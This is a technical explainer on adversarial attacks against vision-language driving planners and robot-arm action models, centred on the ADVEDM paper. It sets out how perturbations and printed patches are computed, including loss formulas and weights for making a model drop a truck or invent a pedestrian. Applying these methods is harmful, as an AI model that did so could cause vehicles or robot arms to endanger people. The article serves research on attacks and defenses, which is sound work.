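# Fine-grained and coarse adversarial attacks on vision-language models that drive cars and robot arms

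## How do vision-language models drive cars and robot arms, and what is an adversarial attack on one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Most VLMs describe pictures or answer questions about them, but researchers also use them as planners for machines. The model receives an instruction and a frame from a car's camera or a camera over a workbench, then produces a sentence about what the car or robot arm should do next. A related type of model, the vision-language-action model (VLA), outputs the movement itself instead of a sentence.

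An adversarial attack on such a model is a change to its input that an attacker computes to make the model err. The change can be noise too faint for a person to notice or a printed pattern in plain view. A coarse attack makes the model misjudge the whole scene, while a fine-grained one changes one object or action in its output and leaves the rest believable. The effect depends a good deal on which part of the model the attacker targets, so it helps to first follow one camera image through the model.

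### Patches and embeddings

Both kinds of model first pass a camera image to a vision encoder, which turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, classifies images very well when it takes them as a sequence of small square patches. The encoders in today's VLMs mostly follow that design. For example, the robot model OpenVLA takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) each of its two encoders produces 256 patch embeddings. That makes a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and a pedestrian in a street photograph of that size might fill a dozen of them.

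A patch embedding is the vector that the encoder produces for one patch. It mainly reflects what is in that patch, with some context from the others. Many encoders also add an element to the sequence that doesn't correspond to any patch. Its output, the [CLS] embedding (for "class"), summarizes the whole picture. *ADVEDM* (2025), a paper on attacks against driving and robot-arm planners, relies on the [CLS] embedding carrying the overall meaning of the scene and the patch embeddings carrying the local detail.

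These vectors become useful to an attacker because some encoders place images and words in the same space. The best-known example is CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. Closeness in the shared space means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96; (3, 4) and (−4, 3) stand at right angles and have a similarity of 0. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. For each image in a batch, the loss that *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) sets out is

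−log [ exp(s₁/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ],

where s₁ is the similarity between the image and its own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a scaling factor that the training also adjusts. The loss falls when an image moves toward its own caption and away from the others. After enough of this, the picture of the crossing lies near the sentence "a pedestrian crosses the street" and far from "a bowl of fruit".

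*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that the training acts on the summary embedding, not on single patches. As a by-product, a patch showing a pedestrian also tends to lie near the word "pedestrian". *ADVEDM* uses this to work out which patches show a given object.

### A model that writes its decision

In the first design, a large language model (LLM) receives the embeddings and writes a decision, which ordinary software turns into control code. *ADVEDM* describes both driving and robot-arm systems this way. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for cars in which an adapter converts the LLM's output into waypoints, the positions that the car should pass through next, and then into brake, throttle and steering signals.

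*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset of linked questions and answers about driving scenes, and a model, DriveLM-Agent, built on the general VLM BLIP-2. Given the street photograph, the model first answers questions about perception (what is there, and where), then prediction (what the pedestrian may do) and planning (what the car could safely do). It then writes a sentence about behavior, for instance that the car is going straight and driving slowly. This sentence corresponds to a label that combines one of five speed classes with one of five steering classes. A last stage takes the image and the sentence and produces the waypoints, choosing each coordinate from 256 bins.

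A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it makes a decision. DriveLM-Agent answers a series of questions, and each answer is added to the prompt for later questions. If the first answer leaves out a pedestrian, the text that later answers draw on leaves the pedestrian out too, although the model still has the image at every stage. How much the decision depends on the chain varies. On recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, Sima and colleagues found that the model chose the right behavior in 61.45% of cases without earlier answers and in 57.49% with all of them. On scenes from Waymo's dataset, which had a camera setup absent from the training data, the earlier answers raised accuracy from 35.70% to 39.73%.

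Sima and colleagues made a second set of questions in CARLA, an open urban driving simulator where a model's actions can change what its camera shows next, but they scored DriveLM-Agent's driving only on recorded images.

Dolphins is the other driving model that attack studies often use. In *Dolphins*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) adapted OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, to driving videos. They first trained it on general images with answers that describe the image, then locate the object in question, then reason about it. They call the result a conversational driving assistant, and its output in attack studies is usually a sentence. A study can therefore report that an attack made Dolphins take a wrong driving decision without any car having moved.

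### A model that outputs movements

A VLA outputs movements without first writing out a decision. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Suppose the photograph now shows a sink and the instruction is to put an eggplant into a pot. Two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, process the image in parallel. SigLIP matches pictures with text much as CLIP does, and DINOv2 contributes spatial detail. The model joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector maps the joined vectors into the input space of a Llama 2 language model. The language model takes these and the instruction and outputs seven tokens, which specify a small change in the gripper's pose.

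OpenVLA divides the usual range of movement in each dimension into 256 bins and assigns them to tokens by overwriting the 256 least used entries in its language model's vocabulary. It therefore picks a movement the way a chatbot picks a word, and it was trained with the same next-token loss. An attacker can use that loss to search for an image that makes the wrong movement token more likely.

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that many later systems used OpenVLA as their backbone. OpenVLA's open weights also make it a convenient target for attack research. Much of the testing uses LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions.

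π0 handles actions differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, started from PaliGemma, an open VLM of 3 billion parameters, and added a network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, which outputs continuous numbers in place of tokens. The input is two or three camera images, a command and the robot's joint angles. The output is a chunk of 50 future actions. To produce it, the model begins with random noise A and applies the update

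A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

ten times, where o is everything that the robot currently observes and v is a direction that the network has learned, pointing from noise toward plausible movements. The name of this method is flow matching. π0 can control a robot at up to 50 actions per second, at which rate one chunk covers a full second of motion. A misleading image can thus spoil a whole stretch of movement, whereas OpenVLA, which runs at about 6 steps per second on a consumer graphics card, takes a new picture before each small step.

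Some newer VLAs put back a chain of thought, which need not consist of sentences. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three forms: a breakdown into subtasks, boxes around the objects that matter, and a predicted path for the movement. The model first generates this reasoning R from the observation O and the instruction I, then samples the action from the distribution P(a | R, O, I). The instruction and the reasoning both affect the action, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they agree.

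### How close these models are to ordinary use

The most obvious obstacle to using VLMs for driving is speed. Guo and Su (2026), in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the control loop of an automated car at roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds and a single VLM inference on typical onboard hardware at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. Some early driving models were even slower. DriveLM-Agent processed 0.16 frames per second, or about one image every six seconds, and Dolphins needed 1.34 seconds per inference on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center processor.

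Engineers have responded by running less language processing in the car. Guo and Su sort recent methods by how much of it remains at inference. Some methods use language only during training. Some replace written reasoning with hidden vectors, and some call the language model only for difficult scenes (about 15% of scenarios in one system, DualDriveVLA). Others still run full language processing on every frame. The choice affects security as well as speed, because an attacker has no chain of thought to corrupt if the model writes nothing while driving, though its vision network is as exposed as before.

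Robot arms are more forgiving, and their models are not especially large. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts most of the VLMs inside recent VLAs between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Black and colleagues had physical robots fold laundry and assemble boxes, but these are demonstrations by a developer. Guo and Su compare driving models on benchmarks such as nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Neither the demonstrations nor the benchmarks establish how many vehicles or robots in commercial service run a VLM or a VLA. The attack experiments of Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and *ADVEDM* also target research models. Their results are relevant to designs that may reach the road or the factory floor, but are weak evidence about the machines already in use.

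### Perturbations and how an attacker computes them

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change that an attacker adds to an image I, so the model receives I + δ instead of I. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. A common choice is 8/255 for each pixel value. Digital images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 100 could end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a change of at most about 3% of the scale.

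The limit just given applies to the largest change in any pixel value (the L∞ norm). Changes can also be measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. *ADVEDM* writes its constraint in the L2 norm but sets ε to 8/255, the customary figure for the L∞ limit. That figure is far stricter as an L2 limit, because changing every value of a 224 by 224 color image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12, nearly 400 times 8/255. *ADVEDM* probably uses the L∞ limit, since an L2 budget of 8/255 would allow almost no change to the image.

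To find a harmful δ within the budget, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Huang and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. They write the update as

δ ← Proj(δ + η · ∇L(δ)).

L measures the attack's progress, for instance how far the image's embedding has moved from the original. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises L. The step size is η, and Proj brings any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. If the attacker wants to lower L, for instance when L is the distance to a chosen target output, they subtract the gradient instead.

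Suppose two pixels have values of 0.500 and 0.700 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.031 (8/255), the most each value may change. Suppose also that the gradient is +2.0 at the first pixel and −0.5 at the second. The most common version of PGD uses only the signs, so the first pixel moves to 0.510 and the second to 0.690. The attacker then feeds the altered image through the model, computes a new gradient and steps again. If the signs stay the same, the first pixel reaches 0.530 after three steps. A fourth step would take it to 0.540, beyond the limit, so the projection sets it back to 0.531. *ADVEDM* runs its PGD baseline for 20 such steps, so a pixel can reach the limit early, and the remaining steps revise which pixels go up and which go down. Each change has little effect by itself, but the attack works because some 150,000 of them push the model's output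 the same way.

Gradients are available because these networks are differentiable from input to output. Sima and colleagues list this as an advantage of VLMs for driving, since it lets engineers train the whole system together. An attacker can use the same gradients to work out which changes to the input will cause a wrong output.

Whole-image noise of this kind changes every pixel slightly, while an adversarial patch changes one region as much as the attacker likes and leaves most of the image alone. Huang and colleagues write the altered observation as (1 − M) ⊙ O + M ⊙ δ, where the mask M equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch is visible, but an attacker can print it. Their patch can be a tablecloth under the objects that the robot handles, and it has to keep working over many frames as the arm moves.

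Attackers apply noise and patches at test time, after the model is trained, whereas a backdoor attack tampers with the model during training so that a chosen trigger later causes the wrong behavior.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

PGD needs a model to compute gradients on, and studies differ in which model they assume the attacker has. Huang and colleagues mainly assume a white-box attacker, who has the architecture, parameters and gradients of the victim VLA. *ADVEDM* assumes a gray-box attacker, who has the vision and text encoders but not the language model. This attacker can steer the embeddings but has to rely on the language model to produce the intended output from them. Wang and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who has no access to the victim's internals. They also rule out repeated queries to the car's model as impractical, because the model runs in real time and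 access to it is limited. Their attacker instead computes the attack on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker does have, and relies on transfer, the tendency of one model's errors to recur in another. Papers use these labels differently. *ADVEDM* presents its gray-box setting as a compromise within the black-box family, so "black-box" in one title can cover knowledge that another study would list separately.

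The studies differ in what they let the attacker physically reach. Wang and colleagues mention devices that interfere with a camera, intrusion into the software that handles its images, patches on traffic signs and noise added to roadside billboards. The attacker in *TRAP* may place a printed patch in the scene, and may measure in advance how the camera views the table and how printed colors appear in its images. None of the three studies lets the attacker alter the instruction. *ADVEDM* explains that the text usually consists of system prompts that the developer has fixed beforehand.

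An attack that needs little knowledge of the model may still need access to the system. A black-box attacker can add noise to the whole image while knowing very little about the model, but they need a way into the camera feed, and anyone who can rewrite the feed could do something cruder, such as replace the whole picture. A patch doesn't require breaking into the system, but *TRAP* computes its patch with full knowledge of a model.

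The gray-box setting also assumes that most developers download a finished encoder, because training one like CLIP takes hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI has published CLIP's code and several versions of the model. Developers focus on training the language model for driving or manipulation, using proprietary data, and keep the resulting weights private. *ADVEDM* therefore argues that an attacker can easily obtain the encoder but can rarely obtain the rest of the system.

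An attacker who downloads CLIP has the same vision encoder that Dolphins uses, because Ma and colleagues kept it frozen. With DriveLM-Agent, an attacker can get even more of the model. Sima and colleagues trained only 12.9 million of its 3.955 billion parameters, about a third of one percent, so anyone with BLIP-2 already has nearly all of it, including the language part.

VLAs fit this pattern less well. OpenVLA's developers had to fine-tune the vision encoder to get good performance, and they suspect that the pretrained version captures too little spatial detail for precise control. Wang and colleagues note that developers of driving models may also fine-tune the entire network. This hardly hinders an attacker targeting OpenVLA itself, since its final weights are public. But if a company trained OpenVLA further on its own data, its encoder would resemble the public one without matching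 it, and an attack computed on the public encoder would have to transfer to the company's version.

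## What makes an attack coarse or fine-grained?

Researchers use "coarse" and "fine-grained" to describe three different aspects of an attack's effect: how much of the image the attacker alters, how much of the model's interpretation of the image changes, and how precisely the attacker specifies the outcome. An attack can be fine-grained in one of these respects and coarse in another.

### Small changes with large effects, and the reverse

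The size of the area an attacker alters is a poor guide to the effect. *ADVEDM* spreads faint noise over a whole street photograph to remove a single object from the model's description of the scene. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used an adversarial patch that covered only about 5% of the image (50 by 50 pixels out of 224 by 224), but it made OpenVLA fail every trial in all four LIBERO task suites.

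Faint noise can be just as destructive. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports average failure rates close to 100% on LIBERO tasks with noise limited to 4/255. Larger patches do make an attack stronger. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), the robot completed 79.75% of its tasks with a patch covering 3% of the image and 20.75% with one covering 10%, when the patches were tested on a model other than the one used to compute them. The larger patch caused more failures of the same kind but gave the attacker no finer control over them.

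An attacker can also specify an exact outcome and still replace the whole scene. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) altered a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair, using a sketch of a Porsche as the target. BLIP-2 then described the picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car. The attack is targeted because the attacker chose the new description, and coarse because the description retains nothing of the armchair. An attacker who did this to a car's planner would control what scene the model perceives but have little control over how it decides to drive in response.

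Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *V-Attack*. They call attacks on the meaning of the whole image coarse-grained, and contrast them with local attacks that change one concept, such as turning a banana into an apple.

### A formal definition

*ADVEDM* defines a fine-grained attack by what happens to the model's decision. It treats the decision as a set of parts D₁, …, Dₙ, one for each object in the image. If t is the object that the attacker wants to affect, and D′ stands for the parts after the attack, the attacker's problem is to

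minimize Sim(D′ₜ, Dₜ)

subject to Sim(D′ᵢ, Dᵢ) > δ for every i ≠ t, and ‖I′ − I‖₂ < ε.

Sim measures how close two pieces of text are in meaning. Here δ is a similarity threshold, not the perturbation, and ε is still the perturbation budget.

Suppose the photograph shows a pedestrian, a green light and a truck, and δ is 0.8. One attack lowers the similarity for the pedestrian to 0.3 but leaves the light at 0.95 and the truck at 0.9, so it qualifies as fine-grained. A second attack makes the model interpret the photograph as a bowl of fruit, and all three similarities fall to 0.1. This attack lowers the pedestrian's similarity further, as the attacker wants, but it violates the condition because the light and the truck fall below δ. Without that condition, the formula would also describe coarse attacks.

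The definition doesn't specify how the model's statement about the target should change. Any sufficiently different statement about the pedestrian would satisfy it, including one that makes the car more cautious. *ADVEDM* narrows this down with two variants, one that removes an object and one that adds one. The formula suits removal better than addition because the original decision contains nothing about an object that wasn't there.

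A bigger difficulty is that a single driving decision, such as "slow down", may depend on the pedestrian, the light and the truck together. In its driving and robot-arm tests, *ADVEDM* could not calculate what share of the other objects the planners still recognized, because the planners don't list every object they recognize. It compared the whole output texts instead. The condition on the other objects is therefore easy to check for an image description, but can only be checked roughly for a decision.

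### The usual coarse objectives

Before 2025, most attacks that used only a vision encoder targeted the whole image. The simplest objective pushes the image's embedding away from its original position by minimizing the cosine similarity between E(I) and E(I′), where E is the encoder, I is the original image and I′ is the altered one. The similarity reaches its minimum of −1 when the two embeddings point in opposite directions, as (3, 4) and (−3, −4) do. This objective doesn't specify what the new embedding should represent, so the attacker can't control what the model recognizes instead.

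Xu and colleagues adapted this idea to VLAs. Let pᵢ be the embedding of the i-th square of the clean image, and p′ᵢ the embedding of the same square after the attack. The main part of their objective, which the attacker tries to raise, is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ].

The first term has the same form as CLIP's training loss, but with squares of the attacked image in place of captions. CLIP's training lowers this loss, while the attacker raises it to stop each square from matching its own clean version. The second term, weighted 0.2 against the first term's 0.8, measures how much the similarities between the squares and the words of the instruction have changed. Neither term refers to a particular object or movement.

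Zhao and colleagues pulled the embedding toward a target instead. The attacker picks a sentence c, such as a caption for an unrelated photograph. With an image encoder f and a text encoder g, their first method maximizes

f(I′) · g(c),

which matches image features to text features (MF-it). Their second method first has an image generator h, such as Stable Diffusion, draw the sentence, and then maximizes

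f(I′) · f(h(c)),

which matches image features to image features (MF-ii).

MF-it looks more direct, and it scored higher on the attacker's own encoder. On one version of CLIP, the altered image reached a similarity of 0.570 with the target sentence under MF-it and 0.302 under MF-ii. A picture that the generator drew from the sentence reached only 0.313, so the MF-it image matched the sentence much more closely than an actual picture of the target did. This advantage didn't carry over to other models. Zhao and colleagues compared the target sentence with the answers of BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. The average similarity was 0.755 under MF-ii but only 0.483 under MF-it, barely above the 0.450 for unaltered images. They suspect that MF-it overfits to the attacker's encoder.

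*ADVEDM* later used both as coarse baselines. In its image-description tests, MF-ii succeeded against the chosen object in 85.2% of trials on average, but only 11.3% of the other objects remained in the descriptions. MF-ii therefore does well on the formal definition's objective but clearly fails its condition.

Nie and colleagues attribute this spillover to the attention layers in a vision encoder, which mix information between squares, so that each square's embedding also carries much of the whole scene. When they compared CLIP's patch embeddings with the word "dog", the highest similarity was 0.22, and the dog didn't stand out clearly in the similarity map. With value features, which are vectors from an earlier step inside the last attention layer, the highest similarity was 0.28 and the dog stood out better. Patch embeddings are therefore less local than their contrast with the [CLS]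 embedding suggests, and an attacker who changes the embedding of the pedestrian's square also changes some of the information about the street.

Newer attacks on the whole scene match the target image more closely. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) aligned every visual token that the language model receives with the token at the same position in a target image. They tested the attack on Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, with full access to the model. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original object was. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack achieved this in 38.2% of 469 image pairs.

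Their comparison with an older method, PA-Attack, shows that pushing a model away from the original object doesn't by itself pull it toward the attacker's target. They adapted PA-Attack to aim at a target, but at 16/255 the model denied the original object in 31% of cases and named the target in only about 0.5%. Pulling toward a target image is also still used. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) does this to make a VLM mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

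### From any failure to a chosen task

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on robots that make the user's task fail, attacks that produce prescribed actions, and attacks that make the robot complete a task the attacker chose. Adding changes to a single object as a fourth outcome gives a scale.

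The table shows how each outcome might look for a delivery van on its way to a station. The van is approaching a crossing with a green light, a truck stopped in the next lane and a pedestrian on the road.

| What happens at the crossing | Outcome | Coarse or fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes a bowl of fruit and gives no driving decision. | Any failure | Coarse |
| The van steers left by an amount that the attacker chose, whatever is ahead. | Prescribed action | Fine-grained if the rest of the decision stays the same |
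| The model reports the light and the truck but no pedestrian, and the van keeps its speed. | One object's presence changed | Fine-grained |
| The van yields to the pedestrian, then drives to a depot instead of the station. | Whole task replaced | Fine-grained, because the model still sees and drives correctly |

The order of the two middle rows is debatable. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) treats them as answers to different questions: how the robot should deviate and which object the attack should affect. An attacker who prescribes the steering knows the movement in advance, while one who hides the pedestrian leaves the speed to the model, although the likely choice is easy to guess.

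A more specific outcome isn't necessarily more dangerous. The pedestrian is in serious danger in the third row but safe in the last, where the outcome is more specific. The last outcome also doesn't require a particular kind of perturbation, since Ye and colleagues pursue it both with noise over the whole image and with a patch.

Studies also differ in whether they check for the outcome their attack is designed to produce. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) compute a patch that drives a robot toward a specified action, and their loss compares the predicted action with that target over many camera frames. Yet they report an average attack success rate for OpenVLA of 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the score evidently counts tasks that the robot failed for any reason. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in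 Robotics* (2024) also reports failure rates for its targeted attacks. These rates are good evidence that the robot failed, but not that it moved as the attacker specified. Ye and colleagues use a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task.

### Is an invalid output harmless?

*ADVEDM* argues that coarse attacks pose little physical threat to planners. The developer's prompt tells the model that it is driving. If an attack makes the camera image look like a plate of fruit with a cat nearby, as in the paper's example, the model can't connect the image to a road, and its chain of thought ends without a decision. In the robot-arm example, the planner can't find the objects in its instructions and aborts the task. In both cases, the control software has nothing to carry out, whereas a valid but incorrect decision would move the vehicle or the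 arm.

The paper's own results show that coarse attacks sometimes succeed. Its three coarse baselines produced valid but incorrect decisions in 14.3% to 19.5% of driving trials, averaged over four models. These figures probably understate the problem, because an attack counted as successful only if the model made the decision expected after the target object was removed or added. A coarse attack that made the car turn into a side street for an unrelated reason would count as a failure. The remaining 80% or so of trials can therefore include other wrong decisions, as well as invalid outputs and outputs the attack didn't affect.

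Conflicting visual signals may also not stop the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues observed what they call semantic fusion, in which the language model combines contradictory signals into one plausible story. In one case they altered a film scene to look like a video of someone peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling something with a knife, but in the film's outdoor setting and with its watermark. On still images at 4/255, 42.4% of cases were partial replacements, in which the model gave valid answers and confirmed the planted object but failed to name it as the main object or to deny the original. Counting complete replacements as well, the model accepted the planted object and still answered coherently in about four in five cases.

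This evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues asked a general VLM short questions about pictures, without a driving prompt that the pictures could contradict. They used a single language model to judge the answers and did not check its judgments against human ratings. A planner with strict instructions may well be more likely to return an error instead of an answer. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a confused model will produce an error message.

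The danger of an attack depends on how the control software responds. It might repeat the last command, brake, or hand control to a person. If the last command to a car at a crossing was to keep going, repeating it could be the worst response. Braking is better there, but a car that stops without warning in a fast lane can be hit from behind, and an attacker who can trigger such stops at will can block a road. A robot arm over a workbench can usually stop more safely, unless it is holding something heavy above someone's hands.

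The stronger argument for *ADVEDM*'s view is that invalid outputs are easy to notice. An operator can log an error message and investigate it, while a valid command such as "continue at the current speed" looks like any other decision. Fine-grained attacks are therefore harder to detect, though coarse ones can still cause harm.

The argument hardly applies to VLAs. OpenVLA and π0 output movements even when the image is nonsense, and neither design includes a way to reply that the scene makes no sense. Xu and colleagues describe how, as a result, the model keeps issuing wrong actions under their patch until the task fails. A developer could add a stop signal or a separate monitor that halts the arm when the image looks abnormal.

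## How can an attack change one object in the model's perception and leave the rest?

An attacker who wants a driving model to overlook a truck has to find the parts of the image that represent the truck, change them, and leave the rest of the street unchanged. *ADVEDM*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presents two attacks of this kind. AdvEDM-R removes an object from the model's perception, and AdvEDM-A adds an object that isn't there.

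### Removing an object

To find the truck, the attacker encodes the word "truck" and calculates its cosine similarity with every patch embedding of the photograph. The patches with the highest similarity most likely show the truck. *ADVEDM* selects the top 20%, or 51 patches in a grid of 256.

This fixed share suits some objects better than others. A pedestrian may fill only a dozen patches, so the selection also includes about 39 patches of road and buildings. A truck close to the camera may fill 85 patches, and the attack then tries to preserve the 34 or more that fall outside the selection.

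Next, the attacker makes a copy of the photograph, M, and blacks out the selected patches. The planner never receives this copy, which only provides embeddings to aim for. The attack then searches for the noise that minimizes

0.5 · L(global) + 2 · L(object) + 0.2 · L(rest).

L(global) is the cosine similarity between the word "truck" and the altered image's [CLS] embedding, which summarizes the scene. If this similarity falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the total falls by 0.10.

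L(object) is the negative of the similarity between the selected patches of the altered image and the same patches of M. It falls as the encoder's output for the truck's patches becomes more like its output for black squares, though a person looking at the altered image still sees the truck.

L(rest) limits changes to the other patches. For each one, the attack multiplies the patch's embedding by its attention weight, averaged over the encoder's layers, and compares the result with the same product from the original photograph. The attention weight determines how much a patch contributes when the encoder combines information from across the image. If the attack compared only the embeddings, the noise could leave the traffic light's embedding intact but reduce its contribution to almost nothing.

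The published formulas don't show whether L(object) and L(rest) are sums or averages over the patches. Averages seem more likely, because a sum over 51 patches would make L(global) negligible, yet the attack succeeds far less often without L(global).

The black squares in M only approximate an empty road. Each patch embedding also carries some context from its surroundings, so the attack aims for the encoder's representation of a street with a blacked-out area. None of the three losses determines how the language model interprets that area. The model may mention nothing there, or it may invent something to fill the space. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) addresses this problem with an attack meant to conceal an object without making the model hallucinate.

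### Adding an object

Adding a pedestrian is harder because the photograph has no pedestrian to start from. The text embedding of "pedestrian" is a poor target because CLIP places image and text embeddings in different regions of their shared space, a mismatch known as the modality gap. *ADVEDM* therefore uses a text-to-image model to generate a reference image, R, that shows only the pedestrian.

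The attacker chooses by hand where the pedestrian should appear, usually a background area with little similarity to the foreground objects. In the experiments, this region is 100 by 100 pixels, about a fifth of a 224-by-224 image.

The attack pulls the [CLS] embedding, which summarizes the whole scene, toward an equal mix of the original photograph's embedding and the reference image's. In two dimensions, if the street had the embedding (1, 0) and the pedestrian (0, 1), the target would be (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. The summary should then reflect both the street and the pedestrian. A coarse attack such as MF-ii would aim for (0, 1), and the summary would no longer reflect the street.

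The attack must also increase attention to the chosen region, since the encoder gives little weight to empty background. With a factor β of 0.4, the target weights are 0.4 times the reference image's weights for patches in the region and 0.6 times the original weights for all other patches. Suppose the weights in each image add up to 1 and the empty region originally had 0.05. Its target becomes 0.4, while the rest of the street falls from 0.95 to 0.57. The region's share of the total rises from 5% to about 41%.

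The final objective again has three terms, now weighted 0.8, 2 and 0.3. One is for the [CLS] embedding, one matches the region's weighted features to those of the reference image, and one matches the remaining features to those of the original photograph under the new weights.

It is unclear from these formulas how β affects the attack. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. If each patch had a single weight and the attack compared features one patch at a time, the weights would cancel out and β would have no effect. The weights can matter only if each feature combines several patches, as happens inside an attention layer, or if the attack compares all the features at once. The paper doesn't specify which applies.

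### The intersection example

*ADVEDM* prints a planner's reasoning about one intersection under four conditions. The table lists what the model mentioned and what it decided.

| Image | Objects in the reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Green light, truck ahead, cars in the left lane | Continue straight at a safe speed and distance |
| Coarse attack | Plate of fruit, table, cat | None |
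| AdvEDM-R, truck removed | Green light | Accelerate |
| AdvEDM-A, pedestrian added | Green light, pedestrian | Brake and yield, then continue |

Removing the truck is the more dangerous of the two edits, because the model's output then shows nothing ahead in the lane and the car speeds up toward the truck. Adding the pedestrian makes the car stop for no reason.

Both attacks left at least the green light intact, but the evidence for the other objects is weaker. The cars in the left lane appear in neither attacked version, and the truck, which AdvEDM-A should have preserved, is missing from the version with the pedestrian. The model may still have perceived them, since a plan to brake for a pedestrian needn't mention traffic in the next lane, but the printed reasoning doesn't show whether it did.

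In the robot-arm example, the planner is supposed to take a CD off a toy car and then put a toy person on top of a triangle. After a coarse attack, it reports an apple, a book, a fork and a doll, and aborts the task. When AdvEDM-R removes the triangle, the planner takes off the CD, finds no place for the toy person, and pauses for instructions. When AdvEDM-A adds a cup, the planner still reports the triangle but plans to put the toy person in the cup.

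The invented cup clearly leads to a wrong action. The missing triangle is less convincing, because the robot does the first half of the job correctly and then stops. Stopping at that point is similar to the error messages that *ADVEDM* treats as harmless when coarse attacks cause them.

### Counting the objects that survive

*ADVEDM* measures how much of a scene an attack preserves with the semantic preservation rate (SPR). An LLM lists the objects in the model's description of the original image, D, and in its description of the altered image, D′. The rate is

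SPR = |D′ ∩ D| / |D|,

the share of the original objects that still appear in the second description.

Suppose the first description lists a truck, a traffic light, a pedestrian, a bicycle and a road sign. If AdvEDM-R removes the truck and nothing else, four of the five objects remain and the SPR is 80%. A perfect removal can't score higher, because the formula counts the truck among the objects to preserve. If AdvEDM-A adds a dog and disturbs nothing, all five remain and the SPR is 100%. A removal that fails completely also scores 100%, since the truck is still there.

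The SPRs of the two attacks are therefore not directly comparable. On everyday photographs, the average SPR is 66.7% for AdvEDM-R and 71.6% for AdvEDM-A, but this gap doesn't show that removal does more damage to the rest of the scene. AdvEDM-R failed in 23.2% of trials, and in those the target itself counted as preserved. If we correct for this and for AdvEDM-R's lower maximum SPR, and assume that every description listed five objects, about 78% of the other objects survived, more than under AdvEDM-A. AdvEDM-R would preserve a smaller share than AdvEDM-A only if the descriptions listed ten or more objects.

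An average also doesn't show how often an attack preserved every other object, as the formal definition of a fine-grained attack requires. If each of four other objects had a 78% chance of being preserved, independently of the rest, all four would be preserved in about 37% of trials. The real share may well be higher, because losses probably cluster in images where the attack went badly wrong. *ADVEDM* reports success and preservation separately, so the share of trials that achieved both is unknown.

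SPR also does not penalize invented objects. If the model replaces the truck with an elephant, the SPR is 80%, the same as for a clean removal. A measure of precision ought to penalize such hallucinations, because they could make a planner stop or swerve.

The second measure, semantic similarity (SS), is the cosine similarity between text-encoder embeddings of the two descriptions. Invented objects do affect it, but so do many other differences. It also has no obvious ideal value, because an SS of 1 would mean that the attack changed nothing and a very low SS would mean that it changed everything.

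### Results on photographs, roads and tabletops

The image-description test used 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and five open VLMs from 2023: LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Otter, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo. For each photograph, the researchers picked a random object to remove or an absent one to add. They computed the noise using the attacked model's own encoders, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

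For driving, they drew 100 road scenes from the benchmark that accompanies Dolphins and 100 from the nuScenes part of DriveLM. Dolphins and three of the general VLMs had to decide what the vehicle should do, and the attacks targeted common objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. For manipulation, they photographed 100 arrangements of objects on a desktop and wrote instructions that involved at least two objects, including the target. EmbodiedGPT, a VLM designed for robot tasks, replaced Dolphins as the fourth model.

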